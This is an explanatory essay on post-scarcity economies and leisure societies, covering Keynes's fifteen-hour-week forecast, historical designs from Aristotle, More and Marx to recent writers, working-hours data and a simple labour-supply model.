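# Post-scarcity economies and the leisure society: what a life organised around free time would require

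## Keynes's forecast and the terms it needs

A leisure society is one in which paid work is no longer the main source of income, standing and daily structure for most adults. No modern country fits that description, though some places come near it, such as a seaside town full of pensioners, whose income doesn't depend on working and who talk about their gardens more often than about jobs. Discussions of such a society usually start from post-scarcity, a condition in which meeting everyone's material needs takes very little human work and a small share of resources. Tap water in a rich city is already roughly like this, because households use what they want and seldom think about the bill. Some things can still be scarce under post-scarcity, such as homes with a view of the river.

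The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the idea its best-known modern form in a short essay, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He first presented it as a talk in early 1928, mostly to student societies. He reworked it for a lecture in Madrid in June 1930, as the Great Depression was setting in, and reprinted it the next year in his *Essays in Persuasion*. Economists long regarded it as a diversion from his serious work. *Revisiting Keynes* (Pecchi and Piga, 2008) collected replies from sixteen economists, four of them Nobel laureates. The prospect of AI that can do most kinds of work has since drawn new readers to Keynes's essay.

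### The arithmetic of the forecast

Keynes began by estimating that, between about 2000 BC and 1700, the average person in the most advanced parts of the world was never more than twice as well off in good periods as in bad ones. He thought living standards changed so little because important inventions were rare and capital (the stock of buildings, machines and tools) failed to build up. Capital began to build up in the sixteenth century, and a great many inventions followed.

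To show what steady accumulation can do, Keynes took the £40,000 that Queen Elizabeth I invested out of the treasure Francis Drake stole from Spain in 1580. At 3¼ per cent a year, with the returns ploughed back in, he had it growing into the whole £4 billion of British foreign investment in 1930. (The exact sum comes out nearer £3 billion, which hardly hurts the point.)

Keynes predicted that by 2030 the standard of life in "progressive countries", by which he meant roughly western Europe and North America, would be between four and eight times as high as in 1930. The forecast relies on compound growth. If income per head grows at a rate *g* each year, after a century it is (1 + *g*)^100 times its starting level, so growth of 1.4 per cent a year gives a fourfold rise and 2.1 per cent an eightfold one. As evidence, Keynes cited a 40 per cent rise in output per head in American factories between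 1919 and 1925, and he thought technical efficiency in Europe was improving by more than 1 per cent a year even in bad times.

Growth of 1 per cent a year would give only a 2.7-fold rise over a century, so the rest had to come from more capital per person. Capital growing at 2 per cent a year increases about sevenfold in that time, but it makes people richer only if the population grows more slowly. Keynes never explained how he combined the two rates.

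Few people in 1930 felt that they were on the way to abundance. Keynes argued that part of the distress came from progress itself, because people were finding ways to save labour faster than they were finding new uses for it. He called this technological unemployment. For example, a farm might buy a tractor and let three workers go in the spring, two years before the factory that could have hired them opens. Keynes thought agriculture, mining and manufacturing might soon need only a quarter of the human effort they had always taken, but he called the unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment".

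Keynes gave little argument for calling technological unemployment "temporary". The economist Jörg Bibow, in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later* (2024), points out that Keynes did not examine how people find new uses for labour. Keynes also left out the possibility that too little spending keeps people out of work, which he took up six years later in his *General Theory*. He seems instead to have expected that saving labour would eventually mean shorter hours for everybody.

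### Two kinds of need, and fifteen hours

Growth shortens the working week only if people at some point prefer more time to more goods. Keynes therefore distinguished two kinds of needs. Absolute needs are those a person feels whatever other people have, such as a cold person's need for a coat. Relative needs are those a person can satisfy only by having more than others, such as the wish for the finest coat in the street. Keynes conceded that relative needs may have no limit, because the standard to beat rises with everyone's income. But absolute needs are limited, and he thought people might satisfy them sooner than they expected and then turn their energies to "non-economic purposes". He concluded that, if there were no important wars and no important increase in population, humanity could solve its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, within a hundred years, or at least have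 the solution in sight.

A society can meet every absolute need and still keep busy pursuing relative ones, especially where people compete for positional goods, whose value depends on others not having them. A comment published by BI Norwegian Business School (2026) argues that this is where Keynes went wrong, because he expected the desire for status and comparison to fade and it grew instead. This is a little unfair to Keynes, who allowed that many people would go on chasing wealth blindly and hoped that everyone else would stop applauding them. But a change in what people admire is much harder to forecast than compound growth, and he offered no mechanism for it beyond abundance itself.

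Keynes meant the fifteen-hour week to satisfy people's need for work. He did not calculate it from the labour that production would require. He thought "the old Adam", his phrase for ingrained human nature, would make everybody want some work in order to be content, and that people would therefore share the remaining work as widely as they could. He called this spreading "the bread thin on the butter". He thought three hours a day would be enough for most people.

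Bibow doubts that Keynes meant the fifteen-hour week as the norm for 2030, since the passage opens with the words "for many ages to come". The text allows that reading, but it also allows the usual one, because Keynes supposes throughout that people are eight times better off "a hundred years hence". He put a firm date on the rise in income but not on the shorter week.

### The dread

Keynes did not expect people to adapt easily to leisure. He wrote that evolution had fitted human impulses to the struggle for subsistence, and that the end of this struggle would deprive mankind "of its traditional purpose". He foresaw a general "nervous breakdown" and believed it had already begun among the wives of well-to-do men in England and the United States. Wealth had relieved them of cooking, cleaning and mending, but they had found nothing they liked better. He quoted the epitaph of an old charwoman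 who looked forward to doing nothing for ever, hearing heavenly music but taking no part in the singing. Keynes thought such a life would be tolerable only for those who did take part in the singing, and that few people could.

His other evidence was the idle rich. He called them an "advance guard", camping in the promised land ahead of everyone else, and judged that most of them had "failed disastrously" at the task. He meant people with an independent income but "no associations or duties or ties". This qualification puts at least some of the blame on the missing ties rather than the free time. The evidence is thin, because it is one observer's impression of a small class in a few countries. Keynes felt sure that ordinary people, with some practice, would use abundance quite differently from the rich of 1930.

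Keynes's hope was moral as much as material. Once piling up capital no longer mattered much to society, people could stop pretending that greed is a virtue and see the love of money for its own sake as a kind of illness. They would honour those who know how to enjoy a day, and humanity would face its "permanent problem" of how to live "wisely and agreeably and well". (The passage also contains a remark tying Jews to the love of compound interest, which Bibow rightly calls antisemitic.) But Keynes thought this change had to wait at least another century, because avarice was still too useful to give up. Until then he recommended only "mild preparations", by which he meant practising the arts of life.

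### What came true

Keynes wrote that how soon people reached abundance would depend on their power to control population, their determination to avoid wars and civil strife, their willingness to leave scientific matters to science, and the margin between what they produced and what they consumed, which sets how fast capital grows. He expected the fourth to follow easily if the first three were in place.

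World war broke out within nine years, but economies still grew. American output per head in 2024 was 7.7 times its 1930 level, according to official figures in DBnomics' *Selected Per Capita Product and Income Series in Current and Chained Dollars* (2025), or 7.0 times measured from 1929, before the slump. Another 4 per cent on the 1930 measure would take it to the top of Keynes's range. Britain's output per head had grown a little over fivefold by 2011, according to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts in *The 15-Hour Week* (2021), and in June 2026 the think tank Avenir Suisse put Switzerland's increase at about six times. These are averages, which can overstate the typical family's gains. In *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, Friedman (2015) projected the 1947–2012 growth in median American family income over a full century and got a rise of just over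 three and a half times, below the bottom of Keynes's range.

Keynes was extending a real trend when he forecast a fifteen-hour week. Friedman gives the American full-time week as 69 hours in 1830, 47 in 1930 and about 39 in 1970. It has stayed close to 39 hours since then, for reasons economists still dispute, and no country is anywhere near fifteen.

### Free time, leisure, AGI and the labour share

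Free time is what remains after paid work, sleep, bodily needs, and unpaid duties such as housework and care. A father who leaves the office at five, shops, cooks, eats, gets two children to bed by nine and goes to sleep at eleven has two hours of free time out of the six between work and sleep.

The difference shows up in the long-run figures. Crafts estimates that a British man aged 20 in 2011 could expect about 99,000 more waking hours outside paid work over his lifetime than his counterpart in 1931, and that roughly a third of the gain went on unpaid work at home. (His figure for men's housework in 1931 is, by his own account, an educated guess.)

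Leisure is the part of free time spent on activities a person chooses for their own sake. A father who has two free hours and spends one at choir practice and the other on the sofa because he is worn out has had one hour of leisure and one of rest. Economists often use "leisure" for every hour outside work, which blurs the distinction behind Keynes's worry. The charwoman in his essay wanted rest, and he feared that people with an endless supply of it would have nothing they wanted to do for its own sake.

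Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do. At a dental surgery, that would include insurance claims, phone calls and fillings, so AGI in this full sense needs machines with hands as well as software.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to owners of capital and land. Suppose a bakery has £100 left from a day's sales after paying for flour and power. If £60 goes to wages and £40 to the owner and the landlord, the bakery's labour share is 60 per cent. Keynes assumed that wages would rise along with output. Pecchi and Piga, drawing on the economist Robert Solow, describe the extreme case Keynes left out, in which robots produce nearly everything, the labour share falls close to zero, and workers can live only if they own some of the capital.

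### Cheap goods, unnecessary work and the freedom not to work

Goods may become cheap, human work may become unnecessary, and people may become free not to work, but any one of these can happen without the others. People who talk about AI and abundance often treat them as a single prediction.

Goods can become cheap while people go on working. Avenir Suisse estimates that a Swiss worker today could easily maintain a 1930 standard of living by working fifteen hours a week. Hardly anyone does, because it would mean giving up the car, the washing machine and seaside holidays.

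Work can also become unnecessary without setting anybody free. A lorry driver replaced by a self-driving truck still has to pay the rent. In Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok compared two futures that sound like opposites, 40 per cent unemployment and a three-day working week. Total hours are the same "to a first approximation" whether 60 per cent of people work full time or everyone works three days out of five, but the hours are distributed differently. The comparison ignores differences in skill, since a redundant driver cannot take over two of a surgeon's days. Even so, it shows that a forecast of total work is little guide to how free anyone will be.

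Some people are free not to work because other people's labour supplies what they need. Keynes's idle rich were in that position, and so is anyone today with a decent pension. A leisure society would have to extend that freedom to most adults, which would require a rule about who receives income as well as labour-saving machines.

### Where AI and work stand in late 2026

As of December 2026, full AGI has not arrived, but AI already does a good deal of office and software work, and some employers report very large time savings. Michael Manos, chief technology officer at the business-data firm Dun & Bradstreet, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, that AI had cut eight hours of work to two. Staff did not go home early, and Manos said, "Now I can get 20 hours of work." Technology workers using AI told researchers from the University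 of California, Berkeley, who observed them that they felt more capable and also busier. A handful of executives and one ethnographic study cannot represent the whole economy, but both sources suggest that the time AI saves goes into more work rather than leisure.

By spring 2026, AI had had only a small effect on jobs. In May, Fortune (2026) reported on a set of studies assembled by a16z, a venture capital firm with a financial interest in the findings. In surveys analysed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, more than 90 per cent of firms estimated that AI had not changed their employment over the previous three years. Census Bureau researchers found modest changes, split almost evenly between gains and losses. Fortune named research from Stanford as the one notable exception. All of these findings cover years when AI was weaker than it is now.

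Growth has also stayed within its old range. American output per head rose 1.8 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026), about midway between the rates Keynes's forecast requires. Business leaders nonetheless expect a larger change. Avenir Suisse cites Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, who predicts a three-and-a-half-day working week for the next generation, and Elon Musk, who foresees a time when nobody needs a job. Tabarrok expects a slower transition than the alarmists do, and he would not leave the shorter week to employers. He told Lichtenberg that the thing to do is declare an AI dividend and create more holidays.

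## Designs for a society with little work, from Aristotle to the present

Tabarrok's extra holidays would leave society much as it is, with jobs providing most people's income and taking up most of their week. Other writers have tried to redesign the whole arrangement, which requires deciding who or what does the necessary work, who is free as a result, what the free time is for, and which institution maintains the system. Few of them settled all four questions, and they disagree most sharply about what free time is for.

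### Slaves, and tools that work by themselves

In *Politics* (c. 350 BC), Aristotle gave the necessary work to slaves. He observed that masters rich enough to avoid toil left the household to a steward and spent their time on philosophy or politics. In his best city, no citizen would farm or practise a craft, because he thought good character and political duty both need leisure. Slaves or foreign serfs would work the land, part of which would stay public to help pay for meals shared by all citizens.

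Aristotle knew that some Greeks thought slavery unjust and contrary to nature. He replied that some people can follow reasoning without being able to reason for themselves, and that such people are better off with a master. But he admitted that nature often gives slaves the bodies of free men. He also recommended promising slaves their freedom as a reward, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were born for slavery.

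In the middle of his defence of slavery, Aristotle named a condition under which it would be pointless. If shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves". He took his examples of such tools from legend and gave no sign of expecting real ones. More than two thousand years later, Paul Lafargue, a French socialist and Karl Marx's son-in-law, thought steam power had met the condition. "Aristotle's dream is our reality," he wrote in *The Right To Be Lazy*, a pamphlet first published in a weekly paper in 1880, which he republished from prison in 1883.

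Lafargue read more into Aristotle's remark than it supports. Aristotle described a master who no longer needs slaves, but did not ask how the slaves would then eat. He also distinguished tools that make something, such as a shuttle, from things that people use, such as a coat or a bed, and he put the slave with the coat and the bed. A slave in this sense helps the master to live, and people would still need that kind of help, such as getting out of bed in old age, even if all the mills were automatic.

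In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen studied the people who still lived on others' work. He argued that their leisure mainly advertised their wealth, and he doubted that it served anything as noble as philosophy. Years spent on dead languages, correct manners or hunting showed that a family was rich enough to waste them, and a man's idle wife and footmen displayed his wealth too. If Veblen was right, gentlemanly leisure was partly a positional good, and it would lose some of its appeal once working people also had free time.

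In his essay *In Praise of Idleness*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1932) credited the leisure class with "nearly the whole of what we call civilization". But he thought it a very wasteful way to produce a civilisation, since for every Darwin there were tens of thousands of country gentlemen who thought about nothing cleverer than fox-hunting.

### Six hours, four hours and three

If nobody is to live on slaves or tenants, everyone has to do some of the work, and a designer then has to say how much. The English lawyer and statesman Thomas More, in *Utopia* (1516), gave the people of his imaginary island six hours a day, three before dinner and three after. (A traveller in the book describes the island, and scholars still argue about how much of it More himself approved of.)

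The traveller argues that a six-hour working day is enough because other countries waste so much labour. He counts the people there who, in his opinion, do nothing useful, including most women, the priests, the landowners with their retainers, and the beggars, and then the workers who make luxuries. If all these people did useful work, he says, a few hours each would meet everyone's needs. A Utopian city can hold 6,000 families, and in the city and the surrounding country hardly 500 able-bodied adults do no labour.

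The Utopians also want very little. They work in leather clothes that last seven years, go out in plain wool of its natural colour, and never change their fashions. Giving up display is a good part of why their working day is short. The six-hour figure also leaves out some work. Slaves do the slaughtering and the dirty work in the dining halls, and the women, besides practising a trade, take turns cooking for thirty families at a time.

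Russell reached four hours by imagining a factory that makes all the pins the world needs in an eight-hour day. An invention then lets the same workers make twice as many. Russell thought that in a sensible world they would all go home after four hours, but that in the actual world they keep working eight, too many pins are made, some employers go bankrupt, and half the workers lose their jobs. As in Tabarrok's two futures, total free time is the same, but half the workers are idle and the other half overworked. The example depends on nobody wanting more pins. Workers who leave pin-making can also make something else that people want, and the invention then yields more goods instead of more free time.

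Russell's evidence for a four-hour day came from the First World War. The armies and munitions factories took millions of people away from ordinary production, yet he claimed that unskilled workers on the Allied side lived better than before or since. To the objection that the war was financed by borrowing, he replied that "a man cannot eat a loaf of bread that does not yet exist". This is true of the world as a whole, but people in Britain ate American bread bought on credit, and many British workers worked very long hours during the war, so it is weaker evidence than Russell suggested.

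Lafargue wanted a law "forbidding any man to work more than three hours a day". He used knitting to show how much labour machines could save. A good hand knitter made five meshes a minute and a circular knitting machine made 30,000, so the machine did in one minute what took the knitter a hundred hours. He opposed the right to work that workers had demanded in the revolution of 1848, calling it a right to misery. He argued that society needs only a limited amount of work, which people should share out like water on a ship in distress.

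Lafargue also argued that short hours make labour scarce and expensive, which leads employers to buy better machines, and that these machines make short hours affordable. According to him, Manchester mill owners adopted an automatic spinning machine because their spinners refused to work the old hours, and England remained the leading industrial nation after its ten-hour law. He credited a two-hour cut with raising English output by almost a third in ten years, but output was growing for many other reasons too. Workers who go home after ten hours instead of twelve can also make up some of the lost output because they are less tired, which would hardly work for workers who go home after three.

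In the third volume of *Capital*, which Friedrich Engels published in 1894 after Karl Marx's death, Marx divided life into a realm of necessity and a realm of freedom. The realm of necessity contains all the labour people must do to live, and it exists under every social system. At most, people can run production together, with as little effort as possible and in decent conditions. The realm of freedom lies beyond this labour, in "that development of human energy which is an end in itself". Marx wrote that "the shortening of the working-day is its basic prerequisite", but he named no target for the day's length. The economics blog EconoSpeak (2024) traces his sentence about the working day to a resolution on limiting it that he had drafted for the International Working Men's Association, an alliance of trade unionists and socialists whose 1866 congress called for an eight-hour day.

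In the same chapter, Marx compares two working days. In the first, workers need three hours to produce their own keep and then work three more for an employer, which makes a six-hour day. In the second, producing their keep takes nine hours, so the same three extra hours make a twelve-hour day. The employer gets three hours of work in both cases, but the more productive workers finish six hours sooner. Marx concludes that a society's wealth depends much more on how productive its labour is than on how long people work.

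Marx did not expect the realm of necessity to shrink by itself, because he thought people's wants would grow along with their power to satisfy them. He also thought every society would need some extra labour to insure against accidents and provide for a growing population. So somebody has to decide how much production is enough. Marx left this to "the associated producers" and did not explain how they would decide. Russell, writing about Soviet Russia, suggested cutting hours gradually and holding a popular vote at each stage on whether to have more leisure or more goods.

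### Cultivation, or freedom from orders

Aristotle held that people work for the sake of leisure, much as they fight for the sake of peace. He distinguished leisure (*scholē* in Greek) from rest, which included games and drinking and was to be used like medicine, at suitable times. He rejected the idea that amusement is the purpose of life, because it would mean that people toil for decades in order to play. He thought leisure was mainly for philosophy and music. He wrote that paid employments "absorb and degrade the mind", so a lifetime of paid work is poor preparation for either.

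Aristotle thought a society could give people plenty of free time and still fail them. His example was Sparta, which trained its citizens for war. He said it collapsed after winning an empire because its lawgiver had never taught them how to live in peace, though military defeat and a shrinking number of citizens explain its decline at least as well. He thought people living in abundance would need self-control and philosophy more than anyone else, since good fortune tends to make people insolent.

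In More's *Utopia*, citizens choose how to spend their free time, but only among approved activities. Most of them read, and many go to public lectures before daybreak. They have no dice, taverns or alehouses, and the traveller who describes the island says approvingly that "all men live in full view". The main job of the local magistrates is to make sure nobody is idle, and citizens need a permit to visit another town.

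The German Catholic philosopher Josef Pieper (1948), in *Leisure, the Basis of Culture*, took Aristotle's idea in a religious direction. Writing in the summer of 1947, with his country in ruins, he defended discussing leisure at such a time on the grounds that Germans had a moral and intellectual inheritance to rebuild as well as houses. He pointed out that the Greeks had no positive word for everyday work and called it *ascholia*, "not-leisure". In his opinion, people who now find it natural to live for their work have reversed the proper order of work and leisure.

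Pieper thought that more time off would not be enough, because leisure is "a mental and spiritual attitude" (quoted in the Gibbons Institute's *Cult*) that a weekend does not automatically produce. He thought it could last only with a living link to worship. Part of his reason, given in a passage reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work, was that people who value everything for its usefulness can pile up goods but never have the kind of wealth that overflows into things nobody needs. Worship, he argued, creates that kind of wealth. A reader without religion may wonder why a string quartet or a long lunch could not do the same. But religious institutions have protected leisure in practice, which gives his view some support. Lafargue, who detested the clergy, noted that before the Revolution the laws of the Church had guaranteed French workers ninety days of rest a year, and that the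 new industrial class had been keen to abolish those days.

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political theorist Hannah Arendt expected automation to empty the factories within a few decades, but feared it would come too late for people to make good use of it. She described the prospect as "a society of laborers without labor" and wrote, "Surely, nothing could be worse." She argued that modern society had taught everyone to see life as earning a living, so that even presidents and prime ministers thought of their offices as jobs. It had also lost the aristocracies that might have remembered how to do something other than work.

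Arendt acknowledged that she offered no remedy. She also gave little evidence that working people had forgotten every activity except labour, by which she meant the endless work that keeps life going, such as growing food and washing clothes. She distinguished labour from making lasting things and from acting with others in public. But people who labour all week also build boats in their garages and run the parish council, so they may lack the time for such activities rather than the ability.

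Lafargue wanted workers to keep the rest of the day and night "for leisure and feasting", with large beefsteaks and good Bordeaux, rather than for self-improvement. He was partly joking, but he seriously objected to moralists deciding how workers should spend their evenings. Russell also thought a man's free time should be "his to use as he might see fit", but he wanted schools to give people tastes that would help them use it intelligently. He conceded that someone who has worked long hours all his life will be bored if he suddenly has nothing to do.

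Much of this disagreement is about where people's tastes come from. Russell believed that city people watched films and football because work had used up their energy, and that with more time they would take up active pleasures again. If he was right, people with more free time will do a good deal to cultivate themselves without anyone's help. Aristotle and Pieper would expect people to spend the extra hours the way they already spend their free time, but neither side had much evidence.

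Cultivation needs somebody to judge which activities are worthwhile, and the judges have usually been people who already had leisure. Veblen gives a reason to distrust them, since they may praise Greek verse because learning it takes so much time. Another reason is that enforcing good taste takes coercion, such as the magistrates and travel permits in More's *Utopia*. A defender of cultivation can reply that a town may offer singing lessons without making anyone attend, which removes most of the coercion. The town still has to decide whether to pay for the lessons, which people who think leisure has to be learned will favour, or add the money to everybody's income, which will suit people who only want to be left alone.

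### Income as a right, or hours in common

In March 1964 more than thirty American academics, writers and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", their word for computers joined to automatic machines. They argued that cybernation would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour, so most people would no longer be able to get their income from jobs. They asked the government to guarantee everyone "an adequate income as a matter of right", but said much less about how people would spend their days.

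One of the signers, Michael Harrington (1965), took up that subject the next year in *Statues of Daedalus*, a title borrowed from Aristotle's self-moving tools. He found two reasons for worry in Sigmund Freud's writings. In his gloomier books Freud held that most people are lazy and that civilisation depends on making them work. Elsewhere he thought that work ties a person to reality and is good for the mind. On either theory, Harrington wrote, the disappearance of work "could be a social and individual catastrophe". The first theory implies that people would need some new discipline, and the second that they would need a new tie to reality, which a choir or a volunteer fire brigade might supply.

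President Johnson convened a national commission on automation in 1964. By the time it reported in 1966, according to The New York Review of Books, the economy was close to full employment and people had stopped worrying about machines. The signers were wrong at least about the timing.

The American anarchist Murray Bookchin shared their confidence in machines but distrusted government. In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971), a collection of essays mostly from the 1960s, he argued that rulers had always used scarcity to justify their power, since somebody had to ration goods and make others work, and that abundance would remove this excuse. He imagined small communities that governed themselves in face-to-face assemblies and ran compact, versatile machines on local sun and wind power. The machines would do the drudgery, while people could keep the parts of farming and craft they enjoyed. A town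 can run its bakery by assembly, but antibiotics and computer chips need long supply chains, and it would be harder for the many assemblies involved to agree on whose orders come first.

The French social philosopher André Gorz doubted that machines would do away with necessary work, and he worried about who would be left doing it. In *Critique of Economic Reason* (1988) he described well-paid professionals who buy free time by hiring poorer people to clean, shop and deliver for them. He saw this as the return of a servant class. He proposed sharing working time so that everyone did a little. In *Paths to Paradise* (1983) he had put the lifetime total at about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work. People could do it in one stretch or spread it over forty years, and in return they would receive an income for life.

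Gorz's scheme fits some occupations better than others. A surgeon who worked the 20,000 hours in one stretch would retire soon after becoming skilled, so a society would have to train many more surgeons or let some people work longer. In *Reclaiming Work* (1997), Gorz dropped the work requirement and came to support a basic income, because he had decided that hours were no longer a sensible measure of what people contribute.

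### Four demands, luxury communism and a reply

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams combined many of these ideas into one programme in *Inventing the Future* (2015). They demanded full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic, which were meant to reinforce one another. People with a basic income could turn down bad jobs, for example, so employers would have to raise pay or buy machines. Lafargue's three-hour law was meant to push employers towards machines in the same way. But the demands could reinforce one another only once they had been won, which Srnicek and Williams thought would take decades of organising.

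The political theorist Kathi Weeks argued at length against the work ethic in *The Problem with Work* (2011). She asked why people who dislike their jobs still judge themselves and their neighbours by how hard they work. Her answer was that the ethic turns a question about who has the power to decide how people spend their days into one about personal character. She supported a basic income and a thirty-hour week with no loss of pay. Many campaigners defend shorter hours as time for the family, but Weeks refused to because that replaces one set of duties with another. She preferred the old trade-union slogan of hours "for what we will". Of the recent writers, she is the furthest from Aristotle on what free time is for.

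Srnicek and Williams differ slightly from her in arguing that freedom requires the means to do things as well as being left alone. A woman who wants to make films but has no camera can't make them, even if nobody gives her orders. Their view brings back some of the appeal of cultivation, because a society that provides the means has to decide which ones to provide.

In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the British journalist Aaron Bastani argued that solar power, asteroid mining, gene editing and meat grown without animals could drive the cost of energy, materials, healthcare and food towards zero. The political task, in his view, would be to stop companies from using patents and monopolies to keep prices up. He preferred free public services, such as housing and transport, to a basic income. Solar panels have since become extremely cheap, but nobody sells metal from asteroids, and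 a programme that needs all these technologies has to wait until the last of them is ready.

The economic historian Aaron Benanav replied to this line of thought in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020). He argued that if machines were replacing workers quickly, output per worker would be rising quickly, but in most rich countries it had been rising slowly. He blamed the shortage of good jobs on slow economic growth, which he traced to a worldwide glut of manufacturing capacity, though better AI could prove this explanation wrong.

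Benanav argued that abundance is more a matter of how people relate to one another than of how much they can produce. People have it when their dealings with others never put their livelihood at risk, so that a cleaner can quarrel with her boss or leave her husband without wondering how she will eat. He thought a society could achieve this without full automation if it shared out the necessary work and gave everyone the basics free.

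| Design | Who or what does the necessary work | Who is free | What free time is for | What holds it together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Slaves, serfs, craftsmen | Citizens | Philosophy, music, politics | The city and its laws |
| More | Nearly everyone, six hours a day; slaves for dirty work | Citizens, under supervision | Study and approved pastimes | Magistrates and common stores |
| Marx | Everyone, with machines | Everyone, after work | Developing one's powers | Common control of production |
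| Lafargue | Machines, and workers for three hours a day | Workers | Feasting and rest | A legal maximum |
| Russell | Everyone, four hours a day | Everyone | Whatever each person likes, with some schooling | Organised production |
| *The Triple Revolution* | Automatic machines | Everyone | Mostly left open | Income guaranteed by the state |
| Bookchin | Machines, plus craft by choice | Everyone | Self-government and craft | Local assemblies |
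| Gorz (1983) | Everyone, 20,000 hours in a lifetime | Everyone | Self-chosen activity | Shared hours and a lifetime income |
| Srnicek and Williams | Machines, as far as possible | Everyone | Left open | Basic income and a shorter week |
| Bastani | Machines | Everyone | Left open | Free public services |
| Benanav | Everyone, in shares | Everyone | Left open | Democratic planning and free basics |

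### The work nobody wants

A society with little work still needs someone to clean the drains, and both More and Lafargue imagined forcing people to do such jobs. More gave them to slaves, and a citizen could become a slave if caught twice outside his district without a passport. Lafargue proposed, as a joke, that a leading politician of the day should clean the public toilets.

Srnicek and Williams would rely on high pay and machines to get the remaining work done. This works if the pay attracts enough people, but it will mostly attract those with the least money, which brings back the servant class Gorz described. Russell kept a limited duty to work. He thought it unjust for anyone to consume more than they produce, and would have asked the heir to a fortune, as well as the miner, to work four hours a day.

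Sharing the work fairly therefore seems to need orders of some kind, even if only a rota. A rota, like one in a shared house, runs well while nearly everyone takes a turn, but when one person stops, the others have to put up with it or find a penalty. Gorz's earlier scheme had a penalty available, because the lifetime income depended on doing the hours. Benanav rules that penalty out, since by his definition a society does not have abundance if people can lose their livelihood for skipping a turn. He relies on people deciding together how to divide the work, and says little about what happens when someone doesn't do their share.

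## Why the working week did not fall to fifteen hours

More, Russell and Gorz each chose a number of hours and reasoned from there. In real economies nobody has chosen a final number, and hours have come down very slowly. The economists Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, used records for 25 countries, mostly in Europe and the Americas, and found that hours worked per head fell by a little under half a per cent a year between 1870 and 1998. A change that small is hard to notice from one year to the next, but over 150 years it roughly halves the amount of work. (The earliest figures are extrapolations for every country except Britain, so the start of the trend is less certain than the rest.)

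Hours per worker also kept falling in the United States after the Second World War. Americans of working age did about as many hours of paid work per head in 2013 as in 1950 only because many more people, mostly women, took jobs. If a husband cuts his week from 45 hours to 38 and his wife takes a ten-hour job, average hours per worker almost halve, yet the household does three more hours of paid work than before.

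Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025) found in *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* that the average worker's annual hours worldwide had fallen from about 3,200 to 2,100 since 1800, with most of the fall between 1860 and 1980.

Since then hours have kept falling in some rich countries and almost stopped falling in others. The Japanese handbook *データブック国際労働比較2026* (JILPT, 2026) gives the latest OECD figures for yearly hours per worker, including part-timers.

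| Country | 1985 | 2005 | 2024 | Average change per year, 1985–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,882 | 1,842 | 1,796 | −0.12% |
| Britain | 1,613 | 1,524 | 1,512 | −0.17% |
| France | 1,654 | 1,519 | 1,491 | −0.27% |
| Germany | 1,666 | 1,432 | 1,331 | −0.57% |
| Japan | 2,093 | 1,777 | 1,617 | −0.66% |

Annual working hours in Britain and France have hardly changed since 2005. In South Korea they fell much faster, from 2,163 in 2010 to 1,865 in 2024. Germans work the fewest hours of the seventeen countries in the handbook, but still more than the 780 a year that a fifteen-hour week would require, even with no holidays.

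Shorter hours per worker need not mean less work per adult, because more people now have jobs. The average employment rate in OECD countries was 72.1 per cent in early 2026, which the OECD (2026) describes as historically high. Gethin and Saez (2026) use this point against Keynes in *How Much Does the World Work?*, calling the belief that people work less as the world grows richer "entirely wrong". In the 160 countries their labour surveys cover, 59 per cent of adults have jobs and work an average of 43 hours a week, or about 25 hours per adult. Americans aged 20 to 59 averaged about 30 hours a week in 1900 and average almost exactly the same today, because women's hours have risen as men's have fallen. Teenagers and old people do work less in richer countries, but Gethin and Saez attribute this to schools and pensions.

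That verdict is too strong. Their figures leave out housework, so a woman who gives up twenty hours of washing and cooking for twenty hours in a shop is counted as working twenty hours more. Such swaps do not explain all of the rise, since Andreescu and colleagues find that in North America and Oceania women's paid hours have grown by more than their housework has shrunk. Boppart and Krusell also point out that women's move into paid work must eventually end. After that, if hours per worker keep falling, the total will fall too.

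### Why a pay rise pulls both ways

Keynes expected richer people to want more free time, but a pay rise also gives them a reason to work more. A plumber who works 40 hours a week at £20 an hour earns £800. If her rate doubles to £40, she can earn the same amount in 20 hours. The income effect is her tendency to work less because she is richer. But an hour off now costs her £40 in lost pay instead of £20, and the substitution effect is her tendency to work more because of that higher cost. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger.

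Inheriting a fortune has only an income effect, because it does not raise the wage a person gives up by taking an hour off. In a chapter of Pecchi and Piga's book, quoted on the website Econlib, the economists Gary Becker and Luis Rayo argued that Keynes was misled by his "advance guard" of idle gentlemen, who had land and shares but no high wage to give up. A surgeon's wealth consists mostly of her future earnings, so she gives up a little of it whenever she takes an afternoon off. If Becker and Rayo are right, people would take much more leisure once their income stopped depending on their hours.

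### A rule for hours

Economists who model long-run growth have usually assumed that the income and substitution effects exactly cancel, largely because American hours per head looked flat after the war. Boppart and Krusell assume instead that the income effect is slightly stronger. When output per hour rises by a factor *G*, hours in their model change by a factor of *G*^(−*v*), where *v* measures how far the income effect outweighs the substitution effect. If *v* is zero, hours do not change.

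The rule can come from a simple account of how people value money. Suppose a worker earns a wage *w* for *h* hours and spends all of it, so that her spending is *c* = *wh*. An extra pound adds *c*^(−*s*) to her wellbeing, so it adds less the more she already spends. An extra hour of work reduces her wellbeing by *h*^*k* through tiredness and lost free time. She works until the gain from an extra hour's pay equals this loss, which gives *w* × *c*^(−*s*) = *h*^*k*. Substituting *wh* for *c* and rearranging gives *h* = *w*^(−*v*), where *v* = (*s* − 1)/(*s* + *k*).

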